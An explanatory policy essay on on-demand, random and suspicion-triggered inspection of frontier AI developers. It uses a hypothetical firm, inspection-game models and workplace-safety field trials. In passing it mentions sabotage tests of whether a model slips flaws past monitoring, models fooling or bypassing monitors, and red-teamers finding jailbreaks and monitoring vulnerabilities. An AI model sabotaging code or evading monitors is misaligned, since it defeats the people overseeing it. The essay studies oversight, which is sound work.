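# Government inspection of AI developers: on-demand, random and suspicion-triggered access to records, systems and staff

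## What an inspection right is and what can trigger it

An inspection right is a legal power to obtain a firm's records, test its systems, enter its premises or question its staff, whether or not the firm agrees. Governments hold such rights over slaughterhouses, banks, drug factories, oil rigs and nuclear power stations, and have often acquired them after a scandal or disaster. After Upton Sinclair's novel *The Jungle* (1906) described vermin in American meatpacking plants, lawmakers sent federal inspectors into plants across the country. After the mortgage crisis of 2008, Congress created a bureau to routinely examine mortgage servicers and payday lenders. In *Regulatory Monitors* (2019), Van Loo surveyed nineteen large US federal regulators and found that since the Civil War the largest of them have steadily gained authority to collect documents and enter private premises without suspecting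 wrongdoing. In *The Missing Regulatory State* (2019), Van Loo noted that large technology platforms such as Amazon, Facebook and Google had stayed unusually shielded from such monitoring.

The same issue now arises for frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Laws identify these companies by computing power, revenue or spending. A government that wants the right to inspect them has to decide when officials may use it. On-demand inspection lets officials look whenever they choose. Random inspection leaves the target or the timing to chance, so that no firm can predict a visit. Suspicion-triggered inspection, or for-cause inspection, requires evidence of a possible breach or danger.

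Suppose a developer called Arden finishes training a new model at the end of February. In its published safety policy, Arden promised to run four tests before staff put such a model to serious work. One is a three-week sabotage test, in which staff give the model chances to slip flaws into code and see whether the company's monitoring catches them. A rival is about to release something, so the head of research postpones this test, and on 2 March the model starts writing and reviewing code for the training of its successor. Nobody reschedules the test, and about thirty employees know it was skipped. Customers will not see the model until mid-September, if at all.

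### What the developer knows and the government does not

Internal deployment, which is what Arden has done, is the use of a model within the company that built it, often before any public release. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) explains why this is so hard to see from outside. A public release produces user complaints, researchers' tests, press coverage and attention from competitors, all of which a regulator can follow without the company's help. Internal use produces none of these. The paper contrasts this with nuclear power, where federal inspectors work on site with real-time access to monitoring data.

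A government also can't learn much about a company's internal AI systems by studying the product on sale. Companies often use "helpful-only" versions in-house, which comply with any request because they lack the safeguards of the public model. An internal system may have permission to read the company's private code, change experimental code and start training runs. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) reports mounting evidence that companies already use systems internally, sometimes long before releasing them, and adds that they may have strong reasons never to release their best future systems.

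Test results and security practices are hidden in much the same way. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) lists what outsiders would need to ask: whether internal models work for seconds, hours or days without a human steering them, what share of the changes to the training process a human expert reviews, whether anyone has tried to get the model to fool its monitors, and who has access to the model. Arden's staff could probably answer most of these questions in an afternoon.

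There are good reasons for some of the secrecy. Charnock and colleagues accept that details of internal use could help competitors, and that details of safeguards could help an attacker, or a model with goals its developers never intended, to bypass them. These risks are a strong reason not to publish the material, but a much weaker reason to withhold it from an official who has a duty of confidence. Charnock and colleagues propose sending the sensitive parts to regulators and trusted third parties through secure channels.

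The gap also affects rulemaking. Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) point out in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* that early drafts of the European Union's AI Act did not address foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which most current AI products are built.

### Reports, voluntary tests and audits

Governments have other ways to find things out, and each has its uses. They differ from inspection in who selects the evidence.

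Under a reporting duty, the firm supplies the information. In the scheme that Kolt and colleagues propose, the developer documents its systems and sends the information to officials, who evaluate it and may ask for more. Suppose a developer called Arden owes the government a quarterly summary of the risks from internal use. Its summary describes three tests and the model's good results on them. Every sentence is true, but Arden could have left out worse results, and officials couldn't tell from the summary alone. Kwon and Casper find this weakness in the quarterly reports that California and New York require of large developers. Both statutes require summaries, but neither gives the state an independent way to check them.

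A request for information is a formal written demand for documents or answers by a deadline, and it falls between a report and a visit. Whether the firm must reply depends on the law behind the request. If the firm must reply and the official chooses the documents, the request is a form of inspection, even without a visit.

Voluntary testing goes deeper than reporting and has found flaws that a report would not have revealed. Charnock and colleagues describe how Anthropic and OpenAI gave British and American government testers non-public versions of their safety filters, in which the testers found universal jailbreaks, methods of getting past the safeguards on all types of request. They also describe how David Rein of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and found several new vulnerabilities. Rein's stay was a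 short version of embedded evaluation, in which an outside assessor works inside a developer for long periods with access to its systems and staff. But in voluntary testing the company decides which systems the testers see and can end the arrangement. In July, for example, Arden might give a government institute the version it plans to sell in September. The institute could test that version thoroughly without learning about the one that has been in use since March.

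In an audit, a body outside the function being examined checks a firm against stated criteria. This is often a private body that the firm pays. An auditor with the right brief would ask Arden for all four test results and notice the missing one within a day. But the client sets the scope, and if Arden limits it to "models available to customers", even a competent auditor won't ask for all four.

A government with inspection powers still relies on the firm. *Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, observes that even well-staffed bank supervisors cannot read everything and lean on material the bank has sorted for them, so the bank can obscure things. An inspection right adds the power to look beyond what the firm has sorted. It works best alongside a reporting duty, since the report gives the inspector something to check. *Verifying Restrictions on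 Frontier AI Research* (2026) notes that the Chemical Weapons Convention combines the two by requiring states to declare their relevant activities and then open facility records to international inspectors.

### Four choices in the design of the right

**What officials may examine.** Officials would look first at records, which are nearly enough in Arden's case. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* suggests that developers keep meeting notes, code changes and logs of computing work, and show selected ones on request. Arden's code history would date the model's first contribution to 2 March, and its computing logs would contain no sabotage test. Inspectors cannot learn from records whether the model would commit sabotage, so someone has to test the system. The LessWrong essay lists what a tester might want: the reasoning text a model writes while working, logs of its output, helpful-only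 versions, and in some cases its internal workings. The essay leaves out training algorithms because they are commercially very sensitive and of little interest to a supervisor.

Access to premises probably matters less for AI developers than for a nuclear reactor. According to the essay, inspectors will probably be able to do most of their work remotely, except perhaps when they examine a model's internals, which they should do at the company's offices for security. Access to staff matters a good deal, because some decisions are never logged. Arden's head of research, for example, may have postponed the test in a corridor conversation. *AI Systems of Concern* (Matteucci, Avin and colleagues, 2023) sets out several inspection schemes for AI developers and concludes that all of them depend on the regulator being able to speak directly with the people responsible for the system.

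**What sets the inspection off.** This is the choice among the three triggers, and the next part follows Arden through each.

**How much notice the firm gets.** Notice is the warning a firm gets before an inspection, ranging from none to several weeks. Under EU law, according to *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), authorities that police AI systems can make unannounced on-site inspections and enter business premises. With a month's notice, Arden could run the missing test and show the inspectors all four results. The public would be somewhat safer, but unless the government checked the dates, it would not learn that the model had been in use without that test before then. Some notice is still useful because it lets the firm have the right people in the building and the documents ready.

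If a company can refuse an inspection without penalty, the right to inspect is only a request. Under American banking law, deceiving a bank examiner is a crime that can lead to prison. Wills, in *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, proposes that the law forbid training above a set amount of computing power unless the developer submits to supervision, meaning continuing oversight by officials with wide access to information and discretion over how to act on it. A company that shut out its supervisors would then lose the right to train above that threshold. Regulators can also penalize a company informally by inspecting it more often, which Van Loo observes inflicts costs in itself.

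A body that suspects a problem can lack the power to inspect. The EU's scientific panel on AI may issue an alert when it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete risk, but *The Law of Stop* (2026) explains that compulsory access depends on the European Commission intervening.

### The three triggers at work

Suppose first that the government may inspect Arden only on suspicion, and that in March it has none. On 10 July an engineer writes to the regulator. Inspectors arrive the following week, ask for the sabotage test by name and establish by midday that it does not exist. An inspection with such a specific tip is almost certain to detect the violation, but this one happens only because the engineer wrote, and by then the model has been writing code for its successor for more than four months. According to Kwon and Casper, an insider who reports a problem has to recognise it, understand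 that it matters legally, and accept the risk to their career despite whatever protection the law offers. If the engineer keeps quiet, the government learns of the skipped test when something goes wrong, or not at all.

Suppose the regulator rolls a die on the first of every month, starting in April, and visits Arden whenever it shows a six. The chance of at least one visit is 42% by the beginning of June, after three rolls, and 1 − (5/6)⁶, or about 67%, by the beginning of September, after six. A visit may not uncover the missing test, because random inspectors arrive without a tip and may spend their time on security or another model. The chance that an inspection finds a violation that exists is called the detection probability. If it is 50% for each visit, the probability that the government knows about the missing test by September falls to about 41%. On these invented numbers, random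 inspection does worse than when the engineer sends a letter, but far better than when the engineer stays silent.

With on-demand power, officials could lawfully enter on 3 March, but they have no particular reason to. In April, an official reading Arden's summary notices that it covers three tests where the published policy lists four. This might be loose drafting, and under a suspicion rule it might not be enough to act on. With on-demand power, the official can ask for the fourth result that afternoon. In a famous case from 1961 that Van Loo recounts, Frances Kelsey, newly arrived at the US Food and Drug Administration, kept demanding better evidence for the sleeping drug thalidomide than the agency usually required, despite heavy pressure from its manufacturer. Thalidomide caused an estimated 10,000 cases of death or malformation among babies in Germany alone. Kelsey had leverage that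 an inspector of an internal model might lack, because the drug could not go on sale without the agency's approval.

But if nobody reads the summary closely, officials with on-demand power will find nothing, because that power covers when they may look but not how they choose where. Kwon and Casper argue that laws letting officials obtain documents, code or models on request have this weakness, since officials must already know what to ask for and from whom, and may never have a reason to ask about internal systems.

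A regulator with on-demand power can set a routine for using it. It can inspect every developer at fixed intervals, at milestones such as the end of a large training run, or at random times, since a power to inspect at any time includes the power to choose the time at random. Fixed dates are easy to administer, but they are also easy for firms to prepare for. Firms cannot anticipate random inspections, which also make it harder for the regulator to go easy on a favoured company, but the regulator gives up some of its own judgment about when to inspect.

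Agencies combine several triggers. *Types of FDA Inspections* lists surveillance inspections, which need no suspicion; for-cause inspections, when the FDA has reason to believe that a plant has quality problems; follow-up inspections after earlier violations; and inspections for new product applications, which the agency conducts in about 20% of application reviews. For food producers, the FDA's *Inspections to Protect the Food Supply* divides surveillance inspections into routine and targeted visits. The International Atomic Energy Agency has few inspectors for many nuclear sites, so it relies on random sampling and remote surveillance. Matteucci and colleagues suggest this approach as a model for an AI regulator on a limited budget. They judge that the nuclear agency has often detected violations, though it cannot prevent them outright.

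### Timeliness, deterrence and detection

These designs can be compared on three measures. The first is timeliness, the delay between something happening inside the company and the government learning of it. For Arden, that delay is measured from 2 March. A single inspection, even one that finds no problems, goes out of date as systems change. Kwon and Casper describe how an internal system that a developer assesses in January can be substantially different by March, after weeks of retraining and new connections to other tools.

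Deterrence is how an inspection right affects conduct that no inspector has yet examined. When Arden's head of research decides whether to postpone the test, deterrence depends on whether they believe that only a colleague's letter could expose the decision, or that officials may ask for the result next month. Detection measures whether an inspection finds the violations that exist, and it depends on access and skill as much as on the trigger. A design can do well on one measure and badly on another. The July visit, for example, is nearly certain to find the breach but comes four months late.

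Inspection is expensive and intrusive, and it takes staff time on both sides. The LessWrong essay concedes that continuous oversight of individual firms is very expensive, which is why it suits industries with few firms and high stakes. Wills adds that some dangers grow with access. Officials who hold developers' secrets become a target for hackers, and those with wide discretion can use it arbitrarily. A regulator in constant contact with companies that pay far better than the state may also slide into regulatory capture, serving the firms it oversees instead of the public.

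## What the theory of inspection predicts about deterrence and detection

Economists treat deterrence as a calculation that a firm makes before any inspector arrives. Let *g* be the firm's gain from breaking a rule, *p* the probability of an inspection, *d* the detection probability and *F* the penalty. A firm that cares only about money complies if

*g* < *p* × *d* × *F*

The right-hand side is the expected penalty, which is the fine multiplied by the probability that the firm has to pay it.

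Suppose Arden has an annual turnover of 40 billion euros and the law caps fines at 3% of turnover, as the EU's AI Act does for providers of general-purpose models. Arden then risks a fine of at most 1.2 billion euros. Suppose also that it gains 300 million by deploying its model before the sabotage test, and that an inspection would uncover the missing test 60% of the time. If inspectors were certain to come, the expected penalty would be 0.6 × 1.2 billion, or 720 million. To deter Arden, the probability of inspection, *p*, has to exceed 300/720, or about 0.42.

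The regulator who rolled a die every month would only just deter Arden from skipping the test. By September, those rolls gave a 41% chance of exposing the missing test, so the expected penalty was about 490 million, assuming the maximum fine. If the regulator usually settles for half, the expected penalty drops to about 245 million and Arden skips the test. If Arden stood to gain 800 million, even certain inspection would not deter it, because an inspection has a 60% chance of finding the missing test.

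The detection probability, *d*, is the chance that an inspection finds a breach and produces enough evidence for a penalty. Heyes (1994) points out that an inspection may fail at either step. If inspectors find 80% of breaches and can prove three quarters of those, *d* is 0.6. Hiring people who can read training logs might raise *d* more cheaply than paying for more visits would raise *p*.

Under the formula, the state could also save money by setting very large fines and inspecting rarely, since fines cost it very little and inspections cost a lot. Dominic Spengler, of the University of York, traces this conclusion to the economist Gary Becker, who argued in 1968 that the best deterrent combines the maximum penalty with the minimum effort at detection. Where the law caps the fine, the state has to inspect more often to achieve the same deterrence.

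### The inspection game

So far *p* has been fixed, but officials choose how often to inspect, and their choice depends on what they expect firms to do. Game theorists study this as the inspection game. Suppose an inspection of Arden costs 15 million euros in working time on both sides. A breach does 500 million euros of harm if it goes undetected and none if an inspector finds it. The table gives the results in millions of euros, Arden's first and the inspectorate's second.

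| | Arden complies | Arden violates |
|---|---|---|
| **Inspectorate visits** | 0, −15 | −420, −215 |
| **Inspectorate stays away** | 0, 0 | 300, −500 |

The −420 is Arden's gain of 300 less the expected penalty of 720. The −215 is the cost of the visit plus the expected harm to the public from the 40% chance that inspectors miss the breach.

No cell of this table is stable. If Arden always complied, the inspectorate would stop inspecting to save money. Arden would then violate, the inspectors would return, and Arden would comply again. The only equilibrium is mixed, meaning that each side chooses its action at random, with probabilities that leave the other nothing to gain by changing its behaviour.

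Arden is indifferent between complying and violating when 300 − 720*p* = 0, so *p* is again 0.42. Let *q* be the probability that Arden violates. A visit costs the inspectorate 15 + 200*q* on average, and staying away costs it 500*q*. The two costs are equal when *q* = 15/300, or 5%. In general, *p* = *g*/(*dF*), and *q* is the cost of an inspection divided by the product of *d* and the harm that finding the breach prevents.

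The fine appears in the formula for *p* but not in the formula for *q*. If lawmakers double the fine to 2.4 billion, the inspectorate can halve its rate of visits to 0.21, and Arden still violates 5% of the time. The political scientist George Tsebelis drew this conclusion about crime and policing in *Penalty has no Impact on Crime* (1990). Spengler (2012) makes the same point about fines in general, that a higher fine reduces inspections but not violations. To reduce violations in this game, the state has to make inspections cheaper or better at finding breaches, or give inspectors more reason to care about the harm.

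There are good reasons to doubt that Tsebelis's result describes real enforcement. Even within the game, it fails for low fines. If the fine were below 500 million, Arden would violate even if inspection were certain, so raising it from 400 million to 600 million would cut violations from 100% to 5%. *Does Punishment Matter?* (Pradiptyo, 2007) rebuilt the payoffs using findings from empirical studies of crime and concluded that harsher punishment may affect offending. *The Response to Fines and Probability of Detection* (Bar-Ilan and Sacerdote, 2001) found that drivers ran far fewer red lights when the fine went up. Tsebelis's result also requires inspectors to cut back as soon as fines rise, and agencies with annual budgets probably don't adjust that quickly.

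### Committing to a published rate

The game also changes if the inspector can make a binding promise. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) builds on a version by the mathematician Michael Maschler in which the inspector announces an inspection rate and lets a roulette wheel, or another device that outsiders can verify, decide each visit. If the inspectorate publishes a rate slightly above 0.42, Arden does better by complying every time, so violations fall from 5% to zero even though the inspectorate visits about as often as before.

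The commitment also benefits the public, cutting its expected loss from 25 million euros (5% of 500 million) to about 6 million, which is just the cost of the visits (0.42 × 15 million). Fines also become useful again. With a fine of 2.4 billion, the inspectorate could publish an inspection rate of about 0.21 and get full compliance at half the cost, much as Becker advised.

Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir (2002) describe this kind of leadership in *Inspection games* as a natural fit for inspection, because an inspectorate can announce how often it will inspect, while a firm cannot openly announce that it will break the law a certain share of the time.

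The promise to inspect at a set rate is hard to keep. Once every firm complies, each visit finds nothing and looks like a waste, so an agency short of money will be tempted to skip it. The commitment therefore needs outside support, such as a statute that fixes the rate or a draw held in public. This matters for the choice of trigger, because an official who uses on-demand power case by case is playing the original game, with its 5% of violations, while one bound by a published random rate is playing Maschler's.

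### A limited number of visits

An inspectorate often has a fixed number of visits, and the firm can count them. The mathematician Melvin Dresher modelled this as a game, which von Stengel later generalised. The smallest version has two periods and one inspection, and the firm can commit at most one violation. The inspector scores +1 for catching a violation, −1 for missing one and 0 if none occurs. The firm's score is the reverse.

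If the firm violates in the first period, the score is +1 if the inspector visits and −1 if not. If the firm complies and the inspector visits, no visits remain, so the firm violates safely in the second period and the score is −1. If the firm complies and the inspector does not visit, one visit remains for the one remaining period, so the firm complies again and the score is 0.

Let *p* be the probability of a visit in the first period. If the firm complies in that period, the inspector's expected payoff is −*p*. If the firm violates, it is *p* − (1 − *p*), or 2*p* − 1. The two payoffs are equal, at −1/3, when *p* = 1/3. By the same reasoning, the firm violates in the first period with probability 1/3. The game is therefore worth −1/3 to the inspector, on a scale where 0 is full compliance and −1 is a certain undetected breach.

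The general version has *n* periods, *m* inspections and up to *k* violations. Write *r*(*j*) for the firm's reward from a successful violation when *j* planned violations remain, and let a firm that inspectors catch pay a penalty of *b* times that reward. Write C(*n*, *i*) for the number of ways to choose *i* things from *n*. Von Stengel proves that the value to the inspector is

−*t*(*n*, *m*, *k*) / *s*(*n*, *m*)

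where

*s*(*n*, *m*) = the sum, for *i* from 0 to *m*, of C(*n*, *i*) × *b*^(*m*−*i*)

*t*(*n*, *m*, *k*) = the sum, for *i* from 1 to *k*, of *r*(*k*+1−*i*) × C(*n*−*i*, *m*)

If the inspector has some visits left but too few to cover every remaining period, it should visit in the current period with probability *s*(*n*−1, *m*−1) / *s*(*n*, *m*). In Dresher's small game, *b* and the reward are both 1, so *s* is 1 + 2 = 3, *t* is 1, and the value is −1/3, as before.

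Under the formula, extra visits improve the value to the inspector. Over twelve months with one possible violation, and with *b* and the reward still at 1, that value is −0.85 with one visit, −0.70 with two, −0.42 with four and −0.18 with six. Raising the penalty *b* also helps. With two visits, an increase from 1 to 5 improves the value from −0.70 to −0.36.

The inspector's best strategy does not depend on how many violations the firm plans or has already got away with. This is useful because inspectors rarely know what they have missed. Von Stengel shows that the result holds only if the penalty stays in proportion to the reward, and a capped fine may not stay in proportion.

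When the inspector commits to the schedule, the firm complies as long as visits remain and violates freely once they run out. If firms can see that an agency has used up its visits by August, they know they can break the rules in September without being inspected. Von Stengel suggests replacing the fixed number of visits with an overall frequency and a public random draw. For example, the agency could roll a die publicly each month to decide whether to inspect, so firms would always face the possibility of another visit.

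### Random or predictable timing

Once an inspectorate has fixed how often it will visit, it still has to decide whether to announce the dates. Announcing them can give a developer time to curate documents or influence how its staff behave, according to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026). But economists have found conditions under which predictable inspections work better.

One such condition is a budget too small to deter everyone. Suppose ten developers face the same choice as Arden and the inspectorate has the budget for two visits a year. If it picks two of the ten at random, each developer faces a 20% chance of inspection, far below 42%, and all ten violate. If it instead announces that it will pick two at random from four named developers, each of the four faces a 50% chance and complies. With five visits a year, it could pick from all ten, and all would comply.

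Lazear (2006), in *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test*, makes a similar argument about speeding and applies it to school exams. For students who find learning hard, Lazear recommends announcing exactly what the test requires, because an incentive spread over the whole syllabus would be too weak to achieve much. Whether to announce what will be checked depends on whether the budget, spread evenly, is enough to change behaviour.

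*A Theory of Optimal Random Crackdowns* (Eeckhout, Persico and Todd, 2010) extends the idea to people who differ in how tempted they are to offend. In its example, half of 100 citizens would commit a crime unless they were certain of being caught, and the police can check 50 people. If the police choose the 50 at random, nobody is certain of a check and half the population offends. If they announce that they will check only the 50 brown-eyed citizens, the tempted half of the blue-eyed citizens still offend, but the crime rate falls to 25%.

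In the general model, a citizen offends if the benefit exceeds the penalty multiplied by the chance of being checked. The best way to allocate checks depends on how many extra people each increase in checking deters. If each increase deters fewer people than the last, the police should check everyone at the same rate. If, over some range, each increase deters more people than the last, the police may do better by dividing people into a heavily checked group and a lightly checked one. Eeckhout and colleagues prove that the police never need more than two groups.

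The plan works only if the police can commit to it and citizens cannot switch groups. A frontier developer might be able to switch, for example by having an affiliate in the lightly checked group do the risky work. A public list of unwatched developers would also be very hard to defend after an accident.

Other models cover the timing of repeated inspections of a single firm. In *Random Inspections and Periodic Reviews* (Varas, Marinovic and Skrzypacz, 2020), a firm's profits depend on its reputation for quality, and the regulator learns the true quality only by inspecting and then publishes it. If the regulator mainly wants the firm to work hard on quality, the best inspections are random with a constant hazard rate, so a visit next week is equally likely however long ago the last one was. With fixed dates, the firm would work hard before each visit and relax afterwards. If the regulator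 mainly wants information, fixed dates are better, since a random visit may come soon after another and reveal little.

Fixed inspection dates are better for catching honest mistakes early, but random dates are better for deterring deliberate breaches. If visits come every six months and an accidental breach begins at an arbitrary time, the next visit is three months away on average. Inspecting whenever a monthly die roll comes up six produces the same number of visits in the long run, but the average wait is about five and a half months, and there is no limit on how long it could be. A firm that breaks the rules on purpose, however, would start the day after a scheduled visit and have six months before the next one, which random dates would not guarantee.

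A regulator that wants both to deter and to detect violations can combine scheduled and random inspections. Varas and colleagues find that the best policy then exempts a newly inspected firm from inspection for a period. When that period ends, the regulator inspects a fraction of the firms at once and puts the rest into a pool for random inspection.

The best timing for inspections also depends on whether the misconduct shortens or prolongs a project. A firm that neglects maintenance until the plant breaks down may not expect the project to last until a distant inspection, so random timing works better because a visit could come next week. When an entrepreneur diverts research money, the breakthrough never comes and the project continues. The entrepreneur therefore expects to be around for the next scheduled review, and fixed dates can deter the diversion at lower cost. Keeping a frontier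 model's safeguards in order looks more like maintenance, which favours random visits. If inspectors sometimes miss things, that is also a reason to leave a gap between visits, because a second look a week later is unlikely to find what the first one missed.

*Dynamic Monitoring Design* (Wong 2022) models an employer who designs the monitoring technology itself. The best design produces rare but informative signals at random times, and when the employer wants lasting effort, a bad signal leads to immediate dismissal. *Relational enforcement* (Wagner and Knoepfle 2021) models a firm that is also supposed to report its own breaches. Periodic inspections secure the most compliance, and the inspector suspends them while the firm admits to being out of compliance, since there is nothing left to discover. This result is the strongest argument in the theory for inspecting on a fixed schedule when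 a regulator relies on developers' incident reports.

### Inspecting past offenders more often

Inspectorates can also choose which firms to inspect based on past compliance. The economist Winston Harrington proposed a model of this in 1988. According to *Regulatory dealing*, he wanted to explain why firms complied a significant part of the time even though the US Environmental Protection Agency rarely pursued the violations it observed and the expected penalties were small compared with the cost of compliance.

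In Harrington's model, the regulator divides firms into a trusted group that it inspects rarely and a watched group that it inspects often. Inspectors move a firm into the watched group when they catch it violating the rules, and return it to the trusted group after a clean inspection. According to Gray and Shadbegian (2005), this system can substantially raise the long-run penalty for violations.

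Suppose Arden can gain 300 million every year, with the same fine and detection probability as before. In the trusted group, the inspection rate is 20% a year and the expected fine is 144 million. Arden therefore violates, for an expected net gain of 156 million a year, until inspectors catch it, which takes about eight years on average. In the watched group, the rate is 40% and the expected fine is 288 million, slightly below the gain. If Arden considered only the current year, it would violate there too.

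But complying in the watched group gets Arden back sooner to the trusted group, where it earns more. Over the long run, Arden averages about 120 million a year if it complies while under watch, and about 94 million if it violates in both groups, even counting the times when inspectors miss the breach and release Arden by mistake. So it complies in the watched group, which amounts to 23% of the time. The average inspection rate is about 25%. If the inspectorate applied that rate uniformly, the expected fine would be about 180 million and Arden would never comply.

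That is a gain from the same number of visits, but Arden still violates whenever it is in the trusted group. Friesen (2001), in *Targeting Enforcement to Improve Compliance with Environmental Regulations*, found a version that needs fewer inspections. The regulator moves firms into the watched group at random, rather than because of past offences, and releases them only after a clean inspection.

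It's less clear that firms reason this way. Cason and Gangadharan (2006), in *An Experimental Study of Compliance and Leverage in Auditing and Regulatory Enforcement*, moved laboratory participants between two such groups and found that compliance changed less sharply than Harrington's model predicts. *Regulatory dealing* offers another explanation of the puzzle, in which the agency tolerates some violations in return for better compliance elsewhere. Gray and Shadbegian note that researchers outside economics put more weight on social norms and company culture. A simpler problem with frontier developers is that governments have inspected them too little to have much of a record on which to base targeting.

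### Suspicion as a noisy signal

Suspicion-triggered inspection uses evidence about the present instead of the past. A signal such as a tip, a gap in a quarterly summary or a news story can point to a compliant firm, or fail to appear when a firm is in breach. Suppose that 10% of firms are in breach, and that a signal appears for 40% of them and 5% of the rest.

Suppose that 100 of 1,000 firms are in breach, and that 40 of those 100 give off a suspicious signal, as do 45 of the 900 compliant firms. An inspectorate that follows every signal makes 85 visits, 40 of them (47%) to firms in breach. Only 10% of random visits would reach such a firm, so a visit based on suspicion is nearly five times as likely to do so. But an inspectorate that visits only on suspicion would miss the other 60 firms in breach.

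The signal becomes less reliable as more firms comply. If only 1% are in breach, 4 violators and about 50 innocent firms give off signals, so about 7% of the suspected firms are violators. An agency that has deterred most violations will find that most of its leads are false.

Deterrence depends on Arden's chance of a visit if it violates. If inspectors can visit only on suspicion, that chance is 40%, and the expected penalty is 0.4 × 720 million, or 288 million. Arden gains 300 million by skipping the test, so it skips it. If the inspectorate also visits 3% of the firms that gave no signal, Arden's chance of a visit rises to 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.03, or about 42%, which is enough to deter it. With 1,000 firms, that takes about 27 random visits on top of the 85 prompted by signals. Random inspection alone would need about 420 visits to deter Arden. On these numbers, adding a few random inspections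 to those triggered by suspicion works far better than using either trigger alone.

An inspector can still benefit from committing to a plan when inspections sometimes produce false alarms. In *Statistical Criteria for Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games*, Avenhaus and Okada (1992) conclude that, under reasonable assumptions, a firm that knows the inspector's procedures in advance will comply even though it could be falsely accused.

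These calculations assume that the firm cannot influence the signal, but a frontier developer writes the summaries, keeps the logs and decides how many employees know about a skipped test. Suppose Arden restricts knowledge of the test to five people and words its summary more carefully, so that a violation produces a signal only 10% of the time. The expected penalty under a suspicion rule falls from 288 million to 72 million, so Arden would pay up to 216 million for that secrecy. If every violator did the same, only 18% of signals would come from actual violators, and 90% of violations would produce no signal. To deter Arden, the inspectorate would then have to visit about 35% of the firms that gave no signal, instead of 3%.

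A suspicion rule can also discourage firms from looking for their own problems. A developer that runs many internal tests and keeps full records produces more evidence against itself, including some false alarms, than one that runs few tests and writes little down. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* identifies a related weakness in reviews triggered by particular events, since the developer must tell the evaluators about the event and may dispute whether it calls for a review.

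Random inspection removes part of this incentive, because Arden can't lower its chance of a visit by staying quiet, but it can still make the visit less productive. Heyes treats the ease of inspecting a firm as something that can change, and a developer that deletes its computing logs lowers *d* for every later inspection, random or not. A regulator can respond by requiring certain records and treating a missing one as grounds for a visit or as a breach in itself.

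### Where frontier AI does not fit the models

Several of these models describe one inspectorate facing a large population of firms, but there are only a handful of frontier developers. If there were five, a rate of 42% a year would mean about two visits, and if the inspectorate drew two names each January, the other three developers could relax once both visits were done. Separate monthly draws for each developer would avoid this. With so few firms, a government could also inspect every one of them each year and randomize only the dates and the records it checks. Dividing developers into watched and unwatched groups makes much less sense, since an unwatched developer might have the most dangerous model.

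The models also assume that money can make up for the harm. A fine of 1.2 billion euros will do little to deter a developer that expects a few months' lead to be worth tens of billions, and a bankrupt company can't compensate the victims of a disaster. Losing the right to train large models, the sanction in Wills's supervision proposal, would be a much larger *F*.

Irreversible harm also changes the inspector's incentives. In the table above, an inspector who found the breach prevented all 500 million euros of harm. Suppose instead that someone has already stolen the model and the harm can't be undone. An inspection then costs 15 million euros and prevents no harm, so an inspectorate that decides case by case does not inspect. Arden expects this and violates every time. For harms of this kind, the inspectorate has to commit to visits in advance and make them early enough to prevent the harm.

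Finally, the models assume that an inspector can recognise a violation. A missing test is easy to recognise, but an inspector who has to decide whether a developer's safeguards were "adequate" may well get it wrong in both directions. Let *e* be the chance that an inspection leads to a fine for a firm that complied. Compliance is then no longer free, and the deterrence condition becomes

*g* < *p* × (*d* − *e*) × *F*

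If *d* stays at 0.6 and *e* is 0.1, the inspection rate needed to deter Arden rises from 42% to 50%. If the vague standard also makes real breaches harder to prove, so that *d* falls to 0.3, the expected cost of violating is only 0.2 × 1.2 billion, or 240 million euros, even when inspection is guaranteed, and Arden would still break the rule.

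## What field experiments found about inspections

The models above assume that firms weigh their chances of inspection before they break a rule. Researchers have tested this in factories, warehouses, road projects and hospitals, often by assigning inspections at random. Inspections seem to change behaviour, though usually by less than their supporters hope. In studies that compared random and targeted inspections, targeted ones have done better.

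### Whether random inspections change behaviour

Many of the largest trials concern workplace safety. Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012), in *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss*, compared 409 California workplaces that inspectors visited at random with 409 similar, eligible workplaces that they did not visit. Levine (2012) told a US House committee that the inspected firms had 9% fewer injuries and paid 26% less in workers' compensation. The researchers found no sign of harm to sales, credit ratings, jobs or wages.

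*Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023) studied a national programme run by the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US workplace safety regulator. Each year OSHA surveyed 60,000 to 80,000 workplaces in hazardous industries and listed those with the highest injury rates, about 3,500 on a primary list and 7,000 on a secondary one. Most local offices could not visit every workplace on their lists, so they entered the number they could inspect into software that picked that many at random. Workplaces did not learn they were listed until an inspector arrived. The inspector walked through the site looking for hazards and discussed any violations with managers, and OSHA typically issued a fine afterwards.

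Johnson and colleagues used the lists from 2001 to 2010 to estimate that each inspection prevented 2.4 serious injuries over five years, a 9% reduction.

Other analyses of the programme are less favourable. *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Workplace Health and Safety Inspections*, a summary by Arnold Ventures, which funded the trial, reports the analysis that the researchers had committed to in advance. Over four years, serious injuries fell by 3% at the workplaces that the lottery chose, and by 4%, or 0.8 injuries per inspection, at those that inspectors actually reached. If inspections had no effect, a result at least that far from zero would occur about 7% of the time, which just misses the usual 5% standard.

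Part of the gap between 4% and 9% arises because inspectors also visited some of the workplaces that were not chosen. By the fourth year after the draw, they had visited 78% of the chosen workplaces and 28% of the others, which made the two groups more alike and hid part of the effect. Dividing the 3% by the difference in inspection rates, 50 percentage points, roughly corrects for this and gives about 6%. The published estimate also covers an extra year, and other changes in the analysis probably account for the rest.

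The U.S. Department of Labor's *Evaluation of the Occupational Safety and Health Administration's Site-Specific Targeting Program* (2016) found no statistically significant effect. Its evaluators used a randomized trial and a design based on the injury-rate cutoffs for the programme's lists. At worksites on the primary list, injury rates fell after inspections in every version of the analysis, but never by enough to rule out chance. The evaluators caution that the programme may have had an effect too small to detect.

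A fall in injuries of a few percent therefore seems likely, and 9% is possible. Even the smaller estimate might justify the expense. An inspection cost OSHA about $3,400. That is $4,250 per serious injury avoided if each inspection prevents 0.8 serious injuries, and about $1,400 if it prevents 2.4.

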